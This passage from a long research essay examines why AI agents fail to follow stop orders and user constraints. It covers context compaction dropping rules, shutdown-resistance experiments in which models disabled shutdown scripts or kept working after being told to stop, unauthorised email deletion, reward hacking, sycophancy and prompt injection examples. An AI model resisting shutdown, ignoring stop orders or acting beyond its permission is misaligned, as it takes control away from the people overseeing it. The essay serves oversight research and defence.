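2. The agent lists and reads emails until the context passes the threshold.
3. The harness asks a language model to summarise the task, the progress so far and the next steps.
4. The harness removes the history and puts the summary in its place.
5. The agent carries on from the summary. If the summary mentions clearing out old emails but not waiting, nothing in the context tells the agent that it ever had such a rule.

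In product-experiment terms, a summary like this keeps the main metric and drops the guardrail metrics. The agent can still look competent because it retains its goal and a record of what it has done.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it tools for listing, reading and deleting emails and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

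The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent). In one session, the summary described the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

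Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent broke a rule it had just received, perhaps because the summary still described deletion as the job. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message, so they are not fully independent.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. Calling a constraint important or stating it late in the conversation helped, but neither reliably preserved it. Shorter histories helped more. In tool-using sessions with 10,000-token histories, the summaries kept about 90 per cent of the constraints.

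The 17 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday use. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small. Each long chat also combined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a rule given at the start would have been one sentence among many finished topics.

### Which rules disappear

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, then a series of routine tasks, and finally a request they could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Seven models never broke the rule while the full conversation was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of trials. They took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of trials when they had never received the rule.

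The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 percentage points |
| Do not email anyone outside the company | 62 points |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Do not delete live company data | 14 points |
| Do not read a secret login key | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |

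Violations of the five local rules in the test rose by 50 points on average, compared with 6 points for the four general safety norms. Models are trained not to disclose social security numbers, so that norm does not have to be in their context, but a company's ban on outside email does. A developer who tests an agent only on general safety norms could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

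Chen also had some models continue from other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the local rules in 7 per cent of trials with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. Even if a company chooses its agent's model carefully, the agent can still break the company's rules if a different model writes the summaries.

Chen kept the summaries short, which made the losses larger. In a separate test, violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. Repeated compaction also made things worse, because a summary of a summary cannot restore a rule the earlier one left out.

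Results from real coding sessions are more moderate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examined 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what to leave alone.

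Salle and colleagues point out that a coding agent can recover much of its task by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. They suspect that models write summaries to help themselves continue the task, which an agent can do without knowing the limits it was given.

The same pattern appeared on a benchmark in which agents had to rebuild a program. They were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The lost rules do not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

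### Keeping rules out of the summary

The repair is to store constraints separately. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any constraint to a list. The harness then attached the list to the summary:

new context = summary + list of constraints

This preserved more than 90 per cent of the constraints. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would follow them, compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Chen reinserted the exact text of the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Agents still completed 99 per cent of the permitted actions, so the drop in violations wasn't due to a general reluctance to act.

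Developers can sometimes get the same protection by putting a rule in the right place. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness did not compact. Putting a rule in the MEMORY.md file protects it in much the same way.

The list has to be updated as the user's instructions change. "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user approves the deletions, and a list that still contains it would make the agent ask again. Storing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In 13 of the 100 inbox sessions, the model failed to follow the rule even after the user repeated it. For deletions, ordinary code could withhold the delete command until the user has approved the specific messages to delete, which would enforce the rule even if every summary dropped it.

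### Messages that did not count as a stop

Yue's stop messages were handled by another part of OpenClaw before they could reach the model. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software had ended a run if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of her three messages matched exactly, although "STOP OPENCLAW" contained one of those words. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her a plain "stop" would have worked.

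OpenClaw treated any other message as ordinary conversation. Depending on the settings, it either passes such a message to the model at the next step or holds it until the current run ends. If it held Yue's messages, as an earlier default would have done, the model had not received them and so did not disobey them. The public record doesn't show whether OpenClaw held them. Willison's description of the screenshots mentions no reply to Yue's question about what the agent was doing, which would fit with the messages waiting in a queue.

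Within about two days, the developers responded by announcing that the software would recognise "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's messages now end a run. The match still has to be exact, so "stop deleting my emails" would go to the model as conversation. A looser match would catch more emergencies, but it would also end the run when somebody wrote "stop putting receipts in that folder".

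Ending a run may not stop background processes the agent has started. OpenClaw's *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to shut these down, so stopping them still depends on the agent's cooperation.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested separately whether agents notice a stop order and whether they obey it. The agents were checking a server's health when an order to halt arrived after their first or second command. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

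| Where the order appeared | Mentioned the order | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials, so not every model fails this way. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. The distinction between noticing the order and obeying it is still useful, because making the order more visible changed what the OpenAI models noticed but not what they did.

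Munirathinam then had the harness watch for a stop command and end the run itself. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23 per cent when the decision was left to the models. The result is to be expected, because the code does not rely on the model to comply. OpenClaw's stop words work in the same way, but in February the list was too short to cover what someone might type in a hurry.

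### Why an agent might resist

Alignment researchers worried about a different problem, in which the agent receives the order, understands it and has a reason to disobey. The cleaning robot has such a reason because it earns no reward once it is off. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent with almost any goal has a similar reason to resist being turned off. That would include an agent whose only goal is to empty an inbox, even if it has no fear of death.

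Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, an agent is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The agent cares about *U* but does not know what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an email agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its clean-up would be worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance that it would destroy something important, at a cost of 20. Acting at once is worth

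0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks and the owner always judges correctly, the good clean-up goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent therefore does better by leaving the decision to the owner. In general,

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

where *E* means the average over what the agent believes. The left side is the value of asking somebody who always judges correctly, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone.

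The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes or the agent becomes more confident. The next table adds an agent that is 95 per cent sure the clean-up is good:

| What the agent does | 70 per cent sure | 95 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an owner who is always right | 7 | 9.5 |
| Asks an owner who is wrong 20 per cent of the time | 4.4 | 7.4 |
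| Asks an owner who approves everything | 1 | 8.5 |

If an owner is wrong a fifth of the time, the less confident agent should still ask, but the more confident agent should not, because it expects to lose more from wrong refusals than it gains from correct ones. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing from asking.

This result depends on the agent caring about what its owner wants. An agent that cares only about the number of emails removed would gain nothing from asking, however uncertain it was about the owner's wishes. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible objectives can also remove the incentive to obey. For example, the agent might rule out the owner's true wishes from the start and then see no useful information in the owner's order.

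The off-switch game also models a weaker kind of obedience than MIRI was looking for in 2014. The agent in the game accepts a stop order because the order is evidence about *U*, whereas a corrigible agent should accept correction even when it is sure that the person is wrong.

### What the shutdown experiments found

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested language models for this kind of resistance in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). The models solved simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. In some conditions, models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs.

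People disagreed about why the models resisted shutdown. The models may have been acting to preserve themselves, they may have been focused on finishing the task, or they may have received two conflicting instructions without being told which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for the last explanation in July 2025, after Palisade published its early results. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared.

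Schlatter and colleagues agreed that wording mattered. Clearer and more emphatic instructions reduced resistance, while prompts that suggested self-preservation increased it. But models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. This fits poorly with the ambiguity explanation, because models usually learn to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. The effect of self-preservation prompts is the best evidence for a survival motive, though a model may just be continuing the kind of story the prompt suggests.

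In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more varied situations. They inserted a stop request at different points in recorded agent sessions and asked a model to respond. Seven models faced six kinds of request in 150 tasks or sessions, with ten possible interruption points in each, for 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

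Most models stopped nearly every time. Overall, they failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4 per cent in real coding sessions and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Without a way to verify the request, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench was often much higher. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents had to read:

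| Model | Failed to stop, with verification | Failed to stop, without verification | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

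Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine stop requests when it couldn't check them, but it also ignored 31 of 32 fake ones. Gemini obeyed most requests of either kind. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, since a model that stops for anyone would be easy to sabotage.

Suspicion does not explain all the failures, because 61 per cent of those in the real coding sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When another message said that the token budget had nearly run out and ordered it to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

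Task focus seems to explain these cases better than a wish to survive. Models often wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. They also stopped most often when told that the task had been cancelled, although that message was also the mildest. A wish to survive would have given them as much reason to resist that message as any other. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and in about half of the failures on the first set of programming tasks, the model gave no reason.

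Even if task focus is the whole explanation, it does not refute the research argument, because Omohundro predicted that agents would resist shutdown in order to finish their tasks. However, the experiments mostly lack evidence of planning. In 77 per cent of the failures in the tests without verification, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, which could also mean that it gave the request too little attention.

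### Approving without looking

Approval can also fail when the agent behaves correctly. It asks before it acts, and the person clicks "yes" without reading the request.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of the tool's permission requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention after many requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. A company could measure attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any careful reader would refuse.

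It would be understandable for users to approve requests carelessly. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes reading them. A user who reads only one request in ten has a 90 per cent chance of approving a particular harmful one without reading it. In the off-switch game, asking an owner who approves everything has the same value as not asking.

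Many people stop answering individual approval requests as they get used to the tool. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

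That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it makes a reliable stop command more important. It also requires somebody to watch, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the three minutes it took Yue to send her messages.

Companies can reduce the number of permission requests rather than rely on people to read them all. Anthropic reported that running Claude Code's commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and websites they can reach, cut these requests by 84 per cent in its internal use. An agent can also ask once for approval of a whole plan, as Yue wanted hers to do. Where possible, it should make changes that people can undo, since they will approve some bad requests.

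### Telling the failures apart

A user who says "the agent didn't listen" could be describing any of four problems. The agent's logs can often show which one it was:

| Failure | What the logs would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot the rule | The rule is missing from the context when the agent acts | Store the rule separately or enforce it in code |
| The stop never arrived | The model received no stop message before its next action | Let software end the run |
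| The agent read the stop and carried on | The message is in the context, but the agent keeps working | Change the training, and let software end the run in the meantime |
| The person approved without looking | The approval came too quickly for anyone to have read the request | Ask fewer questions and make actions reversible |

MIRI's original definition of corrigibility concerns how a system responds to correction, so an agent fails it only if it receives a stop command and carries on anyway. If a person approves a harmful action without reviewing it, the agent may still have been fully corrigible.

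It is less obvious whether forgetting a rule is a failure of corrigibility. MIRI also wanted a corrigible agent to make any subsystem it builds willing to be corrected, and a model that summarises its own work is in effect writing instructions for its successor. In most of the compaction results, the rule seems to have disappeared because the model focused its summary on the task, which can happen without any resistance to correction. But Salle and colleagues note that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in the summary. If an agent dropped a rule for that reason, the omission would be a failure of corrigibility.

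Yue's lost instruction belongs in the first row of the table. Her three messages belong in the second row if OpenClaw held them back and in the third if they reached the model. A better model might have helped with those messages, but only if they reached it.

### Kill switches in law

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the switch itself. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that, besides a working switch, somebody needs the authority to use it and good enough evidence to know when they should.

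People can fail to use a stop switch that works. In February 2026 a man got caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to press it and doing so needed no special knowledge. The man died ten days later.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody might have stopped it, the obstacle in cases of economic and informational harm was usually a lack of legal authority, while in cases involving AI agents it was usually a lack of technical means. Yue's case fits the pattern for agents, since nobody disputed her right to stop her own agent.

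Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how organisations should coordinate a stop or when a system may start again.

Coordination matters because an agent can act on computers that its operator doesn't control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and blocked it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could shut down the agents, but took four days to trace the attack to its agents.

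## How terms move between labs, vendors and researchers (2022 to 2026)

Labs, security vendors and researchers already share some terms, and dated documents show how a few of them spread. If an agent breaks out of one company's computers and into another's, the people who have to stop it need to understand each other's terms.

### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) gave the name "prompt injection" to an attack that Riley Goodside had demonstrated the day before. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. Adding a warning about trick instructions to the prompt didn't prevent this.

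The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, a visitor can type a command that deletes the whole table of users. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the username separately. Willison hoped AI companies could separate instructions from data in the same way, but a reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack.

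The security company Preamble found prompt injection before Willison named it. Preamble later disclosed that it had reported the attack to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and its researchers published a paper on it in the same month as Willison's post. The attack is therefore a multiple discovery in Merton's sense, though Willison's name for it is the one people kept using.

Academics soon took up the name. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Later that year OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its first list of security risks for language models. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers published the instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches models to prioritise a developer's instructions over a user's, and both over text returned by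 tools. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI's security chief addressed the problem by name after the company launched a browser and gave few details about its defences.

The meaning of "prompt injection" widened as the term spread. Willison uses it for attacks that mix untrusted text into trusted instructions. OWASP also includes jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its safety rules. The two attacks need different defences, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim of an indirect injection.

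Practitioners added a case that Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't address, because the definition assumes the model knows who its operator is. A model that obeys an order hidden in an email may be trying to do what its operator wants, but it has mistaken a stranger's words for the operator's.

### Context rot

On 18 June 2025 a user of the forum Hacker News called Workaccount2 complained that models' answers get worse as a conversation grows, especially one full of distractions and dead ends. "Maybe you can call it context rot," the user wrote, in a comment that Willison reposted. Within four months the term appeared in guidance from a leading lab:

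| Date in 2025 | Who used it | What it meant | Who got credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Workaccount2 | Answers get worse in long conversations, especially after dead ends | Workaccount2, from Willison |
| 29 June | Willison | All four of Breunig's context failures | Breunig, for the four failures |
| 14 July | Hong and colleagues at Chroma | Performance falls as the input grows, even if the task stays the same | Nobody |
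| 10 September | hamel.dev, a course website | The same | Kelly Hong |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Models recall less from a context as it grows | Unnamed "studies" |

hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), published almost three months after the forum comment, wrongly credits Hong with coining the term. Chroma probably got it from the comment, since the company's report by Hong and colleagues used the same two words less than four weeks later, but the report does not cite the comment and no other document settles the question. Workaccount2 joined the Hacker News discussion of the report and asked for an easy way to prune a context.

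Chroma added measurements. It tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking a question about it. The sentence and question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, so a harder question could not explain a fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell with length, and fell faster when the question resembled the sentence less. It also fell when the text contained a near miss, such as a professor's writing advice when the question asked about a classmate's. Models also got worse at copying a text as it grew longer, when the text was one word repeated many times with a single different word among the copies. The report does not explain why performance fell with length.

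The remedy for context rot changed along with its definition. Workaccount2 wanted to delete "poisonous tokens", which requires working out which parts of a conversation were mistakes. Gould and Futrell define context rot purely by length in *What Is Context Rot?*, a page for customers of the software company Salesforce. If length is the problem, cutting almost anything irrelevant should help.

Researchers already knew about the decline. In Latent Space's podcast interview *RAG is Dead, Context Engineering is King* (2025), Chroma's chief executive, Jeff Huber, recalls that some of them responded to the report with "yeah, we know", and he replied that nobody else did. The forum comment is good evidence of rediscovery because it is dated and includes a tentative name and a workaround the user had devised from experience, though the user might still have read the research.

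### Sycophancy

"Sycophancy" spread in the opposite direction. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used "sycophants" for hypothetical future models that would do whatever won human approval. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured a milder version and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. A year later Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on people's ratings can reward sycophancy.

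Most of the public first encountered the word "sycophancy" in April 2025, when OpenAI used it to explain why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users. In a fuller account on 2 May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The A/B tests had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy specifically, meaning OpenAI lacked what product experimenters call a guardrail metric for it.

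The borrowing of "sycophancy" is easy to document, since OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against it. In everyday use, the word now mostly means excessive praise. Researchers also apply it to an assistant that drops a correct answer when the user doubts it, a behavior that a company will miss if it tests only for flattery.

### Three kinds of constitution

In December 2022 Anthropic's researchers described how to train a model with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and later compares pairs of answers to supply the training reward. When Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said it meant the word less in the sense of a legal document than in the sense of what "constitutes" Claude.

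Programmers who use GitHub's Spec Kit also write a constitution, a file of principles for one project, such as writing tests before code. The agent reads this file when it plans its work. GitHub's example has numbered articles and a procedure for amendments, so the term is most likely modeled on political constitutions. GitHub credits research by John Lam for the toolkit as a whole but gives no source for the word. Spec Kit works with Claude Code, so its makers knew Anthropic's products, but there is no known record that they took the term from Anthropic.

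Auth0's *Do Not Let Your AI Go Rogue, Guard Against Agentic Misalignment* (2026) uses "constitutional rules" in yet another sense, to mean ordinary program code, which the company says belongs "in your infrastructure, not in a prompt". Auth0 sells software that controls who can log in to a system and what they can do there. Borrowing is more plausible here because the article discusses Anthropic's research, though it doesn't credit anyone for the word.

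A customer who hears that an agent has a constitution can't tell whether it was used to train the model, sits in the model's context or runs as code outside the model. Even a constitution that runs as code may not enforce every rule it lists. Auth0's sample code lists four rules, including one to keep a full record of every decision, but its checking function tests only two.

### How a term gets around

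Breunig's list of context failures attracted little notice when he published it. In Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025), he recalls that it became popular only after Karpathy used the term "context engineering" and people looked for something to read about it. Chris Potts, a Stanford professor, had told Breunig that he could "just wait for Karpathy to say it" instead of arguing with people who were too excited about AI to listen.

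Willison, among others, pointed readers to the list, for example on Hacker News. Huber had promoted the term "context engineering" in April 2025, two months before Lütke and Karpathy did. The earliest dated use of a term is therefore poor evidence of who spread it.

Terms also spread through Willison's blog, where he has tried to define words in 54 posts. In one of them, from August 2026, he credited Niklas Gruhn with "meat proxy", a term for people who paste AI output to their colleagues without reading it. An update added that Frank Allenby had used much the same phrase in March.

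Labs can receive credit for terms they did not coin. Anthropic wrote that "context engineering" had already "come to prominence", but The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* presented it as the company's new approach. In February 2026 Jones defined context engineering in a video, which gzkit, a toolkit for managing coding agents, summarised in *Agent Input Disciplines*. The definition in that summary repeats the central phrase of Anthropic's word for word, but gzkit may have supplied the wording itself.

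Many programmers probably learn terms from products. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a feature called compaction, so a programmer can use the word daily without having read about what summaries leave out. Security staff learn "misalignment" and "scheming" from OWASP's lists and from vendors' explanations of them. Programmers also hear research ideas in conference talks, such as Grove's on specifications.

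People also take terms with them when they change jobs. Everett Smith worked on the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) while at the policy institute RAND, and also co-founded a start-up called Watertight AI. The start-up uses two research terms to describe its tools, which are built to detect and correct "reward hacking and misalignment" in companies' agents.

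Incidents can spread a term faster than arguments can. Three days after Willison's first post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work. Strangers used prompt injection to make it print nonsense and threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database filed Willison's post as a report on the case. Researchers can also turn an incident into a test, as they did with the one involving Yue's inbox.

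### Borrowing inside practitioner advice

Some advice that looks homegrown draws on research. Product Compass cites Anthropic's work in its framework for intent, along with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Breunig makes the same point from his past work with the video game industry, where bonuses depended on scores from Metacritic, a site that averages reviews. Many people in business know some version of the law, so citing it is weak evidence of contact with alignment research.

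Auth0 borrows from researchers more openly. Its article opens with a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o1-preview, told to beat a strong chess program, rewrote the file that stored the position. Auth0 credits "AI researchers" with the term "specification problem", which means the difficulty of stating what you want so that nobody can game or misread it. It applies the term to an agent told to maximise user engagement.

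The article attributes misalignment to the specification problem and leaves out inner alignment, so a reader would conclude that a perfect specification produces an aligned agent. It also credits DeepMind studies with finding that agents with any long-term goal will seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. No experiment could establish that for every goal, and Omohundro originally supported the claim with a theoretical argument.

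Auth0 takes the problem from alignment research and its main remedy from access control. Its authorisation system, OpenFGA, can let a support agent read the billing records of account 42 and no other. This is a sound way to limit damage, but an agent that raises engagement by annoying users would need no forbidden access. Auth0 nevertheless claims that it is "structurally impossible" for a misaligned agent to get past its three layers of checks and cause real damage. A few lines later, it partly concedes the limitation, saying that these checks prevent only failures somebody anticipated and recommending monitoring as well.

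Labs also pass on research lessons without the research terms. According to gzkit, Anthropic's advice for long coding jobs includes telling the agent that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". gzkit classifies this as intent engineering, a term Anthropic doesn't use there. A programmer can copy the sentence into a prompt as a precaution against reward hacking without being warned that such instructions can fail, as METR's trials with o3 showed.

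Jones also recommends that, before delegating a task, you list the ways a capable and well-meaning helper could do exactly what you asked and still not give you what you needed. This is even closer to the research, because such failures nearly match Krakovna's definition of specification gaming. gzkit traces the exercise only to Jones, and it could as easily come from managing people as from alignment research.

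### Who gains from a name

A vendor can profit from naming a problem that its product addresses. Huber, whose company Chroma sells retrieval software to people who do context engineering, told Latent Space that "context rot implies the need for context engineering", and that the newer term "elevates the status of the job". Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations on testing, auditing and overseeing AI agents could expand the market for companies that some of them work for or helped to found. These financial interests don't make the claims false, and the researchers who told Huber they already knew about context rot in effect confirmed Chroma's result.

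Labs might prefer to describe a model's fault as a mistake in how customers use it, since that leaves customers to fix it. This is conjecture, and some documents are evidence against it. Anthropic attributes the decline in performance in long contexts to the architecture of language models and the data they learn from, and OpenAI blamed its own training for sycophancy. There is some evidence of a related pressure, though it is one person's recollection of private conversations. Breunig told Chroma that at least three people who train models at leading labs had said their bonuses depended on benchmark scores, which would give them a personal reason to care more about a model's scores than about how it behaves for customers.

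Researchers gain from novelty because journals and colleagues reward it. Merton's work on priority disputes shows that scientists have long cared about being first, but the claim that researchers coined the terms discussed here to seem original is mostly conjecture. The host of a course credited Hong with "context rot", and there is no sign that she asked for the credit. Anthropic's team coined "agentic misalignment" for behaviour that overlaps with older research on deception and self-preservation, but it openly borrowed the comparison with insider threats from security.

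### How "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines a word that nearly everyone in the field uses. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how concepts of harm expand. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. Haslam calls the word's later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, horizontal creep, and its spread to milder behaviour, such as a single unintentional act, vertical creep.

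Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of "AI safety" has expanded horizontally to other kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, and vertically to less severe harms, from injury and trauma to anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots.

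A broader idea of safety can make developers look for harms they would otherwise ignore. It can also improve safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use), because developers then have to state which harms each case covers. But it can overload the field and cause quarrels about its priorities. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

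How much the meaning of "safety" has expanded depends on the baseline. Extinction is an addition to what the word means in industrial safety, but it was a central concern of alignment researchers long before chatbots, so for them the addition is discrimination. Fearnley and Habli rely on selected quotations and do not count how often people use each meaning. Terms can also narrow, as when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, a change the paper mentions but does not discuss.

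The meaning of "agentic misalignment" broadened in less than a year. In Anthropic's June 2025 study, it meant that models deliberately acted against the company that deployed them. By May 2026, Auth0 was also using it for an agent that pads its code because quality is measured by the number of lines.

### Cooperating without agreeing

Labs, vendors and researchers could agree on definitions by adopting a standard taxonomy. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about priorities for AI security. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, so the participants seem to have considered it inexpensive and useful but not urgent.

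The agenda gives examples of the confusion. "Alignment" can mean alignment with one user or with society's values. "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting a country from the effects of AI. "Control" can mean steering AI in general or a specific set of guardrails for very advanced systems. Gekker and colleagues propose a public glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how different groups use each term, and tests of whether new definitions help people understand. They warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about words come from disagreements about ideas, which an official definition would hide.

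Some terms may also be better left loose. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer introduced the concept of "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Their example was a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens for a theory of how environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could all work with the same specimens and maps without sharing a purpose.

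A web developer can use OWASP's entry on prompt injection as a reason to restrict an agent's tools, a lab can use it to set a training target, and an auditor can use it to decide what to test. They don't need to agree on why models obey planted instructions, because they can all look at an email containing such instructions and see whether the agent followed them.

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy, suggests that a broad term such as "ethical AI" can help different groups unite behind one programme. Lawyers have a similar idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. The review also cites an experiment on the effect of wording. People who read about crime described as a "virus" emphasised public-health responses more than people who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups still preferred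 law enforcement.

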